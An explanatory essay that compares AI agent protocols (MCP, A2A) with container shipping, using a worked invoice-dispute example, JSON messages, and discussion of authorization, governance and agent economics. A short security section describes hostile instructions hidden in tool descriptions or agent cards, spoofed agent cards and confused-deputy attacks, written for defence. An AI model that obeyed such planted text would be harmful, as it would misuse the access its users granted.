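# Will standard software interfaces for AI agents drive automation as the shipping container drove trade?

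## What is being compared

A shipping container is a sealed metal box of standard size that moves between ships, trains and trucks without anyone unpacking it. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over several steps by calling software) exchanges with the programs a business runs on. The AI company Anthropic released one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and several writers have since compared agents to the container. Both the container and the protocol replace many one-off arrangements with a single agreed interface (the point where two systems meet), and world trade grew enormously as the container spread. Whether agent protocols could do something similar for automation depends partly on what the container and the protocols each replaced.

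### Cargo before the box and after it

Before containers, most goods other than oil, grain and similar cargo crossed the sea as break-bulk, which dockworkers loaded piece by piece. Francis Ebel describes the process in the National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978). A shipper loaded goods into a truck or rail car at the factory. At the port, workers unloaded them into a shed on the pier, where they sat until the ship arrived and a gang carried them aboard. At the destination port, workers followed the same steps in reverse. Stowing the ship took great skill because one hold usually carried many shipments, all loaded and unloaded through the same hatch. Goods for an early port could end up underneath goods for a later one. Crews laid temporary floors, put up partitions and packed the gaps.

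In 1954 the freighter Warrior sailed from New York to Germany with 194,582 separate pieces of cargo, according to a National Academy of Sciences survey described in the Progressive Policy Institute's *World shipping container capacity has grown six-fold since 2000*. The cargo weighed 5,015 tons, an average of about 26 kilograms per piece, which is roughly what one person can lift. It included 74,908 cases, 24,036 bags, 53 wheeled vehicles and 1,525 packages whose type could not be determined.

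Machines could do little with such mixed cargo. A 1932 US Department of Labor study defined general cargo as "heterogeneous commodities in an endless variety of containers", and Ebel points out that mechanization implies a standard article or a repeated operation. The ships' small hatches made the work harder, as did pillars and brackets that got in the way of stowage. No one controlled the whole job, because the ship, the terminal and the loading crew answered to separate companies, which had different interests and knew little of each other's problems. Depending on the trade, port costs were 60 percent or more of the whole system's cost.

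The shipping container gave cranes, trucks and trains a standard object to handle. Goods go into the box at the start of the journey and come out "only at the final destination" (Rosenstein, 2000, *The Rise of Maritime Containerization in the Port of Oakland*). The basic box today is 20 feet long, 8 feet wide and 8.5 feet high, and a 40-foot box counts as two. A device called a twistlock turns inside a fitting at each corner to lock the box to a crane, a truck chassis, a rail wagon or another box, according to the technology site Make Tech Easier. A crane that can grip these fittings can lift any box, whatever is inside. A container truck separates into tractor, chassis and container, so the ship needs to carry only the container.

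Containers were in service before the shipping lines agreed on a size. Sea-Land, the trucking magnate Malcom McLean's company, used 35-foot boxes. Matson, which served Hawaii, chose 24-foot ones after studying its own trade, and Grace Line's Caribbean ships took 20-foot ones. The box was only one part of what Ebel counts as the innovation. The National Research Council study also includes the container ship, the terminal, the land vehicles, the transfer equipment, the links with other forms of transport and the management systems that tracked it all.

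### What an agent does, and why connecting one was laborious

IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* defines an AI agent as a system that performs tasks autonomously for a user or another system, designing its own workflow and using the tools available to it. A tool here is one operation that software offers, such as "look up a customer" or "create a ticket". *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) traces agents back three decades to symbolic programs that followed hand-written rules, and finds that old and new agents share the same loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. The newer ones use a large language model to decide.

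A language model by itself only produces text. To act on anything, it has to produce a request in a fixed form, which an ordinary program then carries out. The program returns the result, the model uses it to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent stops without finishing it. The agent therefore depends on this program, which until recently someone had to write separately for each pairing of an AI application with a service.

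Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol* describes an assistant that helps sort a company's support tickets. The assistant needs the customer's history from the sales database, articles from a knowledge base, and a way to pass hard cases to staff through the company chat. Each of these three connections needs its own custom code, which may break when a vendor changes the address or format its software uses to accept requests.

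The code took a lot of work to write because the services had so little in common. According to Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, each hand-made connection needed its own way of proving identity, converting data and handling errors. AI companies tried to simplify this. In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a model call outside programs in a structured way, and other providers followed with similar mechanisms. But the mechanisms differed between platforms, so developers had to write the same connection several times, and a plugin made for one company's store didn't work in another's. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) adds that developers had to change the code whenever they switched models or tools.

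Under a shared protocol, the maker of a service writes one program, an MCP server, that offers the service's tools in the agreed form. The maker of an AI application writes one matching client. In principle, any client can then connect to any server.

### The arithmetic of a common interface

The usual argument for such a protocol is that it reduces the number of integrations needed. If each of m applications must connect to each of n services, custom code requires a separate link for each pair, or m × n links. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs one adapter, for a total of m + n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 5 agent frameworks and 20 tools, which need 100 integrations without MCP and 25 with it. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Twenty applications and 500 services need 10,000 custom links or 520 adapters, a ratio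 of about 19 to 1. Adding one more service then takes 20 new custom links or one adapter.

*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how an application maker that wants ten tools has to build ten integrations, and a toolmaker has to build one for each application it wants to reach. The saving from a standard interface disappears if the number of either applications or tools is small. A firm with one AI application and 30 services needs 30 custom links without the standard, or 31 adapters with it if the firm has to write them all itself. The firm saves work only because somebody else, usually the software vendor, has written most of the adapters once for all customers. The saving is therefore across a market, and a single firm's share of it depends on which adapters vendors have already written.

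It also rests on two assumptions that seldom hold exactly. The first is that every link is wanted, but nobody needs to connect a payroll system to a design studio's drawing assistant. In the example of 20 and 500, if firms want fewer than 520 of the 10,000 possible links, or about 5 percent, custom code takes fewer pieces of work than the standard. The second assumption is that every piece costs the same. A server built for general use has to handle users and purposes its maker didn't foresee, so it may well cost more than a link built for one known purpose. If firms want one link in ten, and a custom link costs one unit and an adapter two, the custom route costs 1,000 units in total, slightly less than the 1,040 for the standard route.

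These figures are invented, and they can also mislead in the other direction. How many links people want depends partly on what a link costs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* predicts that a lower barrier will bring in more tools, and connections that nobody would have paid a programmer to build may be worth having once they are nearly free. The count also leaves out repairs, which custom code needs every time a vendor changes something. The formula counts the pieces of connecting work, not how much anyone does with the connections.

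### Who draws the comparison, and what they mean by it

The advisory firm Forrester uses the container analogy most literally. Its *Rules In The Agentic Shipyard* concerns digital asset management, the software in which marketing departments keep their images, video and brand material. Vendors of that software have been bundling in their own agents for tasks such as tagging and translation, but customers have been slow to adopt them. Forrester reports that some of the more advanced customers first build an internal framework and then require every agent to fit it. In the analogy, the customer's framework is the chassis and the vendors' agents are the containers. An agent that cannot "twist-lock" into place "will sit on the dock unused", however good it is. The requirements for fitting go well beyond message formats, and include logging of each step, limits on privileges, secure access to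 the firm's data, cost reporting and a safe way to roll out new versions.

The corner fitting was valuable because it was the same in every port, but Forrester's customers each define their own framework. If 500 firms write 500 frameworks, a vendor has to fit one agent to all of them, which is the problem a standard was supposed to remove. Forrester partly addresses this by asking that agents support the emerging common protocols and work across different vendors' platforms, but its security and data requirements would still vary from firm to firm.

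A second version of the comparison stresses how long the change took. In a March 2026 post on the social network Nostr, which linked to an essay in the publication Sideband, shawn (2026) recalled that half the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to inland Europe in 1960 went on ten miles at each end. Every port, crane, warehouse and customs form was designed on the assumption that a person had to handle every crate. The container was "just a steel box", but it changed the unit that moved through the system, so everything from railcars to insurance and labor contracts had to change too. That took twenty years. In this account, the assumption now starting to break is that "the user is a person".

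If Forrester is right, the obstacle is fit, and a firm can use an agent once it meets the firm's requirements. If the Sideband argument is right, even an agent that fits perfectly may be held up for years by the systems around it. The writer Sangeet Paul Choudary, whose book was reviewed by The Digital Transformation People, also invokes container shipping, but mainly to argue that AI redistributes power among firms by changing how they coordinate.

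IBM likens MCP to a USB-C port, which suggests a device that works as soon as somebody plugs it in. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) instead compares agent protocols to those of the internet, but describes the analogy as imperfect because the US Department of Defense paid for most of the early internet, while private companies pay for nearly all agent protocols, and agent protocols have spread much faster. The container comparison is useful because it draws attention to the supporting infrastructure, such as cranes and yards. It is weaker when applied to the contents. A crane driver can move a sealed container without knowing what is inside, but an agent that fetches a customer's record has to understand the record, and a common message format does not guarantee that it will.

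### Availability, use and effect

The "spread" of a technology can mean its availability (whether it is in place for people to use), its use (how much work passes through it), or its effect (how much it changes cost or output). A technology can be widely available but little used, or widely used with little effect.

Containers could be available without being used, as Grace Line found. In 1961 the company converted two ships to carry 476 containers each on its Caribbean service. It had the ships, the boxes and the deck cranes, but dockworkers' unions in Venezuela refused to handle the containers, and the venture failed. McLean's Ideal-X did put containers to use. On its first voyage, from Newark to Houston in April 1956, it carried 58 boxes of real freight, a tiny share of the nation's cargo. The voyage became famous for its effect on the cost of loading, which McLean estimated at 16 cents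 a ton instead of $5.83, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. That estimate covers loading alone, not the door-to-door price a customer paid.

For agents, the most widely quoted numbers mostly measure availability. Docker (2025), a software company that backs the foundation now hosting MCP, reported more than 10,000 public MCP servers a year after the protocol's release. A server that no agent ever calls would still count towards that total. For Red Hat's support assistant, use would be the share of tickets on which it fetches the customer's history. Effect would be a quicker, cheaper or better answer, which does not automatically follow from use. A log of calls would record a success when a tool ran, even if the user got no benefit. In a talk summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, Yashasvi Misra of the company Everpure described this result when developers give tools vague names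 and descriptions: "Even if the tool ran, the user lost."

Most of the disagreement about agents and containers concerns the steps between these measures. One view is that common interfaces will speed automation, because the cost of custom connections keeps agents away from work they could already do. Another is that common interfaces will change little until firms rebuild their procedures, permissions and records, much as the ports had to rebuild. A third is that capable agents need no common interface, since they can read the emails, PDFs and screens that people use. In *Standards in the age of AI*, Iker Echave takes this third view seriously but rejects it on behalf of DCSA, the body that sets digital standards for container shipping.

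## How agent protocols work and what they leave open

Resolving a disputed invoice is ordinary office work that involves the records of two companies. Suppose a furniture maker buys hinges at $5 each. The supplier bills it for 480, or $2,400, but the furniture maker's warehouse counted only 400. A clerk asks an AI agent to sort out the $400 difference. The agent gets the furniture maker's records through MCP. It reaches the supplier's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol from Google that lets one agent find another and hand it work.

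### Looking up the invoice

The accounting software has an MCP server, and the clerk's AI application contains a matching client. The client starts by asking the server which tools it offers. Without its technical fields, the request is a single line:

```json
{ "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with a list. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which states what information the tool needs and in what form:

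```json
{ "tools": [ {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "description": "Look up a supplier invoice and its warehouse receipt",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "invoice_number": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["invoice_number"] } } ] }
```

The application gives this list to the language model together with the clerk's request, and the model picks a tool. It has little more than the name and description to go on, so bad wording can lead it to the wrong one, and a long list makes the choice harder. The schema helps at the next step, because software can automatically reject a call with no invoice number in it. Once the model has chosen, the client sends the call:

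```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_invoice",
              "arguments": { "invoice_number": "7731" } } }
```

The server looks up the records and returns the result:

```json
{ "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": { "billed": 480, "received": 400,
                         "unit_price": 5.00, "status": "approved" } }
```

Calls can fail in two ways, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages. If the request is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the model probably can't fix. If the request is valid but the operation fails, perhaps because no invoice has the requested number, the server returns an explanation in the call's result. The model can then correct the number and try again.

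A tool call can also pause partway for more input. If the agent calls a tool that holds back a payment, the server can return a result marked "input_required" with the question "Hold $400 of invoice 7731?" The application shows the question to the clerk, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. The people who wrote the server and the application determine whether the clerk ever sees such a question. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

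### Asking the supplier's agent

The furniture maker's agent has now confirmed the discrepancy but cannot explain it. Perhaps the supplier sent the other 80 hinges in a second box. The supplier could publish MCP tools for searching its shipping records, but may not want customers searching them. A2A lets it keep those records private. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the calling agent can see a description of the other agent and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans.

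The description is a file called an agent card, which the supplier publishes at a fixed location on its website. It covers what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. A shortened card might look like this:

```json
{ "name": "Hinge supplier billing agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [ { "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
                             "protocolVersion": "1.0" } ],
  "skills": [ { "id": "invoice-disputes",
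                "description": "Checks billing disputes, issues credit notes",
                "examples": ["You billed us for goods we never got"] } ] }
```

The furniture maker's agent reads the card, finds a suitable skill and sends a message:

```json
{ "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": { "message": { "parts": [ {
    "text": "Invoice 7731 bills 480 hinges. We received 400. Please check."
  } ] } } }
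```

The supplier's agent can reply immediately or open a task, which has its own number and moves through defined states such as "working", "completed" and "rejected". A task can also pause. In A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the example is a request to book a flight, where the agent has to ask which cities the customer wants to fly between. Here the supplier's agent asks for evidence:

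```json
{ "task": { "id": "task-52",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": { "parts": [ {
        "text": "Please send the signed delivery receipt." } ] } } } }
```

The furniture maker's agent sends the receipt under the same task number. When the supplier's agent finishes, it returns the output, which A2A calls an artifact:

```json
{ "task": { "id": "task-52",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
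    "artifacts": [ { "name": "Credit note", "parts": [ {
      "data": { "amount": 400, "status": "approved" } } ] } ] } }
```

This might take seconds or days. The furniture maker's agent can check on the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier's system an address to send them to. The supplier's agent may well use MCP internally to search the shipping records, but the furniture maker doesn't see that.

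### Why MCP dropped sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP client had to open a session before it could request a list of tools. Anthropic had designed the protocol for one application connecting to one program on the same computer (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The client and server exchanged details about themselves once, and both stored them until the connection closed.

Sessions worked badly on large online services. A busy service runs many identical copies of a program, and a device called a load balancer spreads requests among them. Only the copy that had opened a session had any information about the client, so the operator had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of session data. A dropped connection lost the session, and the two sides had to keep exchanging messages to hold the connection open.

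The revision dated July 28, 2026 removed both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, and should also identify the client. With the field names shortened, the invoice lookup becomes:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_number": "7731" },
    "_meta": { "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
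               "clientInfo": { "name": "accounts-assistant" },
               "clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

Any copy of the server can handle this request. The request type and tool name also travel in headers outside the message, so a company's network equipment can route or block calls to a particular tool without reading the message. Servers reject a request if its headers and message don't match, according to Model Context Protocol's release candidate notes (2026).

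A server may still need to keep information between calls. If it opens a file on the hinge dispute, it can return an identifier such as D-52, which the model includes in later calls. In the announcement of the final version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model also has to attach the right identifier to the right call.

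Under the new rules, if the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the request again as a new one, with a new number, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). Repeating a lookup does no harm, but repeating a call that pays the supplier $2,000 could pay it twice unless the server has its own way of recognizing duplicates.

### What changed in authorization

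The clerk's agent still needs permission to see the invoice. MCP handles this with OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons on the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. If the agent's first call includes no proof of permission, the server rejects it and directs the client to the authorization server, which issues permissions. The clerk approves the access in a browser, and the client receives an access token to send with every later request.

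A token covers particular permissions, such as reading invoices but not changing them. If the agent tries to hold a payment, the server can reject the request and identify the missing permission, which the client can then ask for. Each token works with only one MCP server, and that server must reject tokens meant for other servers.

Most of this existed before the July revision. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the revision's six changes as refinements of long-established practice. Clients must now check an authorization server's identity when its response includes it, and they cannot reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. These rules matter because an agent may deal with many servers, and an attacker who runs one could try to obtain codes meant for another. The other four changes clarify how clients find the right authorization server, how desktop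 applications register, how to request access that lasts through a long task, and how to add permissions without losing earlier ones.

Authorization remains optional in MCP as a whole. The final specification does not require OAuth, although Jaiswal's guide, written a week before the release, listed it as a requirement. Servers must implement "proper access controls", but their developers can interpret that phrase in many ways.

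Large companies complained that every employee had to approve every connection separately. InfoQ (2026) describes an extension called enterprise-managed authorization, which moves that decision to the company's existing log-in system. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that an administrator approves a connection once, and employees get access through the groups they already belong to. The clerk would then have access to the accounting server because they work in accounts, but that would not necessarily mean anybody had approved holding this particular payment.

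### Who runs the protocols

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation hosts. A2A moved there on August 17, 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) into A2A two months later. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organizations in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

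In *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation defends this arrangement on its own behalf, arguing that direct competitors will build on a protocol only if none of them controls it. Changes to MCP go through written proposals, and a proposal cannot become part of the standard until the project's test suite includes a matching test.

Neutral governance has not made the protocols stable so far. A2A's first stable version, frozen in March 2026, changed the message format so much that programs written for the previous version could not read its messages. The JavaScript software kit took another four months to support the new version. MCP's July revision also broke existing software, although its maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. Shipping lines with boxes of the wrong size had to replace them or adapt their equipment.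 Changing standards is easier for software makers because one program can support two versions at once, as A2A's kits do.

Other protocols cover jobs that these two leave out. A2A's fixed file location helps only if the furniture maker knows the supplier's website. Finding an unknown supplier takes some kind of directory, and A2A has no standard for one. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several contenders. Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched the newest, Agentic Resource Discovery, in the summer of 2026. AGNTCY, originally from Cisco, covers discovery and identity, and the Agent Network Protocol routes messages without a central registry. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how people find services can influence which ones they find.

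Payment has its own protocols too. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The buyer's and seller's agents discuss products and prices over A2A, and AP2 handles authorization to pay. OpenAI and Stripe have the Agentic Commerce Protocol, whose initials are also ACP. The furniture maker needs neither payment protocol, because it can pay the undisputed $2,000 through its bank as usual. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that the number of protocols reflects "a land grab" at an early stage.

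### Procedures written for agents

The agent can now look up an invoice, hold a payment and question the supplier, but it doesn't have the furniture maker's rules, such as whether to hold the full $2,400 or only $400, and whether a manager has to agree. A tool's schema doesn't supply these rules because it covers only the inputs to a single operation. A machine-readable workflow, a business procedure written so that software can follow it, covers the order of the operations, the permissions they need and how to handle exceptions.

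The simplest kind is an instruction file. AGENTS.md, another of the foundation's projects, is a text file that tells agents how to work on a particular project. It can include constraints, approval policies and the limits of the agent's role, according to Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*. Programmers use it for their code, but an accounts department could write the same sort of thing:

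```text
If the billed and received quantities differ:
1. Hold only the disputed amount. Pay the rest on time.
2. Ask the supplier for an explanation.
3. If the dispute is over $1,000, ask the purchasing manager first.
```

A skill packages instructions like these for one type of job, along with any scripts or templates the job needs and a note on when to use the skill. The agent loads it when a matching task comes up. A company can therefore have one skill for invoice disputes and another for expense claims without making the model read both every time.

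In both cases the model reads the procedure as text. Xiong and colleagues describe AGENTS.md as something that "constrains how an agent may act", which seems too strong. A model can misread a rule or lose track of it during a long task, and nothing in the file would block a tool call that breaks the rule. An access token that doesn't cover payments prevents the agent from making them, regardless of what it has read.

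Formal process descriptions are older and stricter. Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a standard for diagrams that show a procedure's steps, its decision points and who is responsible for each part. A program called a workflow engine can run such a diagram. If the diagram puts the manager's approval before payment, the engine waits for the approval. But somebody has to foresee every branch, and the diagram may not have one for a supplier's reply that the other box is coming on Tuesday.

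A company can have an engine control the sequence and the approvals while an agent handles the steps that require reading and judgment. MCP and A2A don't require any of this, so an agent with a full set of tools and no procedure can comply with both protocols.

### What "approved" means

Both companies' systems returned the word "approved". In the furniture maker's software, it might mean that purchasing approved the original order, while in the supplier's it might mean that billing has accepted the credit note but finance still has to confirm it. An agent that didn't check what each "approved" meant could wrongly tell the clerk that the matter was closed.

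MCP can check the form of a reply quite thoroughly. A server can publish an output schema that its results must match, so a client can count on "status" being one of, say, four permitted words. But the schema cannot ensure that another company uses those words in the same way. A2A has a similar gap. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare notes that a skill on an agent card consists of names, tags and examples with no defined meaning, so a model or the client's own rules must match tasks to agents. Even "completed" only means that the supplier's agent finished the job, so an investigation that found the furniture maker in the wrong would also end as "completed".

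This is less of an obstacle for language models than it was for older software, because a model could detect the ambiguity and query the supplier's agent about what "approved" means. But the answer would apply only to that exchange, and neither company could rely on the next agent to check. Trading partners that exchanged electronic documents before agents existed had to agree on shared vocabularies for the same reason.

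### Who authorized it, who is liable and what gets logged

If the supplier later finds proof that all 480 hinges arrived, it will want its $400 back and will want to know who agreed to the credit. The furniture maker can produce a record of the completed task. If the supplier's server checked an access token, the supplier can also tell which client made the request. Neither record shows that a person with the authority to grant a $400 credit approved it.

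A2A has a task state for such approvals. When an agent needs a credential or a person's consent, it can mark the task as requiring authorization, explain why, and wait. If the task came through a chain of agents, each can pass the authorization request back up the chain. Ghumare notes that this state grants no permission by itself, and that an agent must not assume a credential from one pause covers later messages. Each company still decides when its agent has to pause. The supplier might let its agent credit $50 or $50,000 without asking, and the agent card has no standard field for that limit.

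The contract between the two companies, and the law that applies to it, would determine who bears the loss. But A2A's design can make the facts harder to establish. Xiong and colleagues observe that the secrecy protecting the supplier's methods also complicates debugging, verification and the assignment of liability. The furniture maker cannot see whether the supplier's agent searched the shipping records or accepted the claim about missing hinges without checking.

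Good logs would help, but the protocols require little logging. MCP recommends, but does not require, that clients log their use of tools for audits. A2A tasks have identifiers and can include a message history. MCP's July revision standardized the names of the fields that monitoring software uses to follow one operation through several programs. Each company still decides which records to keep and for how long. Even a complete technical log might show that the agent held the payment at 10:42 but not which rule it was following or who had agreed to that.

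Container shipping has a similar division of labor. The bill of lading and the shipping contract, not the corner fitting, settle who owns the cargo and who pays if it arrives damaged. A gap in a protocol therefore isn't necessarily a fault if something else fills it.

### Text that an agent should not trust

Agents have a security problem that most software doesn't, because they act on the text they read. Tool descriptions and agent cards from other organizations become part of the model's input, where hostile instructions can look like ordinary information. Someone could also publish a fake copy of a supplier's agent card with only the address changed, so that work and data go to the wrong place.

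A2A lets a card's owner sign it digitally. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but the furniture maker still has to check that the signer is its real supplier. Similarly, under MCP, clients must treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Agent protocols also face the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns of this risk when an MCP server connects a client to another company's service. Narrow permissions limit the damage, as does the rule that each token works with only one server. When agents work in a chain, each one can read the credentials that pass through it, so Ghumare advises sending credentials by a separate route.

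### What the protocols cannot express about group decisions

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, studied a more ambitious use of agents, in which several reach a decision together. In their example, a company asks five agents to judge whether a proposed system meets its compliance requirements. They compared five protocols, including MCP, A2A and IBM's ACP, against six requirements: rules for membership, structured debate, voting, a record of minority views, referral to a person, and an audit trail that reveals tampering. They counted only what each specification defines, not what a developer could build on top of it.

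None of the three protocols fully met any requirement. MCP got partial credit for its audit trail, A2A for membership, and ACP for membership and debate. The other 14 of the 18 combinations of protocol and requirement got no credit. If one agent sent another a "no" vote, the protocols would carry it like any other text, with no rules for counting it.

Some of Kang and Diponegoro's scoring seems harsh. They mark referral to a person as absent from A2A, although a task can pause for someone's approval. Their definition requires a protocol to set both the mechanism and the conditions for referral, and A2A leaves the conditions to each agent. But they say a protocol earns partial credit for covering part of a requirement, which A2A arguably does. They also count ACP separately although it has merged into A2A, and they assessed the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 revision added no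 voting or debate, so the main result probably still holds.

Most of these gaps wouldn't affect the invoice for 80 hinges, which doesn't require a vote, but the lack of an audit trail and of a way to refer decisions to a person would matter. Kang and Diponegoro think developers could in principle add all six functions to A2A through its extension mechanism. They consider MCP a poor fit because it connects clients to tools. They knew of no such extension when they wrote, but estimated that the gap could narrow significantly within six to twelve months.

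## The view that common interfaces will speed automation

People who expect agent protocols to speed automation reason in four steps. First, a shared protocol makes each connection cheaper to build. Second, firms connect services that were not worth connecting before. Third, each new service makes every agent more useful, which attracts more users and then more services. Fourth, once enough firms have joined, their agents can pass work to one another without custom arrangements, so the furniture maker with the missing hinges could query any supplier in the world. The first step is arithmetic, but the other three are forecasts about what people will want and what firms will allow.

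### Cheaper connections, and more of them

The first step of the argument holds wherever many applications and services need to connect to each other. The protocols' backers say that building these connections was the expensive part. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, engineers in supply chains and finance repeatedly faced this cost when they combined agents built on different frameworks. In Model Context Protocol's July 2026 announcement, Tina Schuchman of Microsoft credits MCP with taking the company's agent-building platform "from dozens of integrations to thousands". Both have an interest in the protocols' success, and neither gives a figure for the cost.

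Cheaper connections will lead to many more useful ones only if many of the missing ones are worth more than the new, lower cost. Suppose the furniture maker could save $5,000 a year by connecting an agent to its accounting software, $600 by connecting it to a freight company's tracking service, and $80 by connecting it to a library of fabric samples. If a custom link costs $3,000 a year, only the accounting link is worthwhile, and the net gain is $2,000. If a standard link costs $300 a year, the tracking link becomes worthwhile too, though the fabric link still doesn't, and the net gain rises to $5,000. Of the extra $3,000, $2,700 comes from the cheaper accounting link, which the firm would have had anyway, and only $300 comes from the new tracking link.

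The figures are invented, but firms do tend to build their most valuable links first, so the ones they add when the price falls are usually worth less. It would take a great many of them to transform a business. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect cheap agents to produce that much new activity. An agent can keep trying after repeated failures and watch a market for months, so people will attempt things that were never worth their own time. For example, an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027.

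### Why one more service might help every agent

Agents may benefit from a network effect, as telephones did when more people bought them, because many tasks need several services at once. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of preparing for a meeting, which may involve a calendar, recent chat messages, emails and shared documents. An agent that can reach all four can write a briefing instead of only reporting the meeting time from the calendar.

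Ten services make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. But the pairs are not equally useful. For example, few people will ever need their payroll records and fabric samples in the same task.

The network effect also works through the market, because software vendors have more reason to write MCP servers when many AI applications can use them, and makers of AI applications have more reason to support MCP when there are many servers. New standards often fail because each side waits for the other, but MCP got past this stage quickly. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so a vendor could write one server and reach the customers of several rival AI companies.

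Demand for servers, however, seems to be concentrated on very few of them. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the tracking site AgentMarketIndex, matched entries in the official MCP registry with download counts for the software packages they name. In early December 2026 it listed 78,140 servers. The 24,806 with a readable count had about 99 million installs in 30 days, and ten of them accounted for 64 million, or 65 percent. The ranking misses servers that run on a vendor's own machines, because nobody has to install them. If the pattern still roughly holds with those included, a typical agent gains a lot from a few popular services and almost nothing from the 70,000th.

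### Doing business through agents

The last step, from connected software to work that moves freely between firms, has the most economic theory behind it. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the seller keeps to them. When this costs more than giving the job to an employee, the firm does it in-house.

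Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents could do these tasks at very low cost. If agents do them well, firms will pay outside providers for more of the work they now do themselves. The furniture maker might stop employing someone to chase late deliveries and instead pay by the shipment, using whichever provider is cheapest that week.

Much of this saving would come from the agents' abilities, with or without a common interface, but the interface matters for agents' access to platforms. Shahidi and colleagues, who write mainly about consumers, distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent needs little setup and can use the platform's own data, but it may steer users towards what profits the platform, and users cannot take it elsewhere.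 Some platforms already use terms of service, technical rules and lawsuits to keep outside agents away.

Easier transactions can also overload a market. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more of them and have more trouble finding the right candidate. Easier search doesn't always bring prices together either. Price differences between sellers mostly survived the internet, though many economists expected it to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could even widen these differences by matching each buyer so closely to a particular product that rival products stop being substitutes. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

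*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, David Rothschild's published reply to their paper, puts more weight on who controls access. It draws on his earlier work with colleagues, which contrasts two possible markets. In an open "web of agents", a consumer's assistant agent can deal directly with any business's service agent, and the cost of communicating could fall almost to zero. In a "walled garden", a platform restricts which agents can communicate. It can then keep switching costs high even though the technology has made switching easy, and so keep most of the gains.

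Rothschild favors the open market but regards walled gardens as the status quo, because controlled access carries less risk for those involved. In this account, the biggest changes come late. At first, agents help with tasks inside existing workflows, and then people shift their time to other parts of the work. New markets would emerge only after firms redesign the workflows. These markets would sell things too small for a person to bother buying, such as pieces of content that cost less than a cent.

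An open protocol doesn't guarantee an open market, because a shop can run a standard MCP or A2A service and still refuse every agent except its partners'. One of the larger uses of A2A so far is somewhat like this. The phone maker Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its assistant, Celia, and the apps on its HarmonyOS system, the Agentic AI Foundation reports. Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to Celia and to other phone makers' assistants, so that a user can ask an assistant to send a message or start a video call. With the protocol, Tencent presumably doesn't need a separate design for each phone maker. But these are large companies that chose to work together, and their situation is very different from one in which an unknown supplier's agent accepts a dispute about hinges.

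### A model of coordination costs

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, turn the hopeful view into a formal model. They are the founders of Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for business agents. Their claim is that coordination costs used to grow with the number of connections between components, and that with agents and shared protocols they can grow with the number of tasks instead. In slightly simplified notation, the total cost over a period is:

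```text
C = aE + Σ(b·k^γ + d·q·k²) + gT
```

The first term is the cost of integration, where E is the number of connections to maintain and a is the cost of each. A protocol reduces the growth of E from roughly quadratic to linear in the number of providers. The last term, gT, is the cost of oversight, which is assumed to be the same for each of the T tasks.

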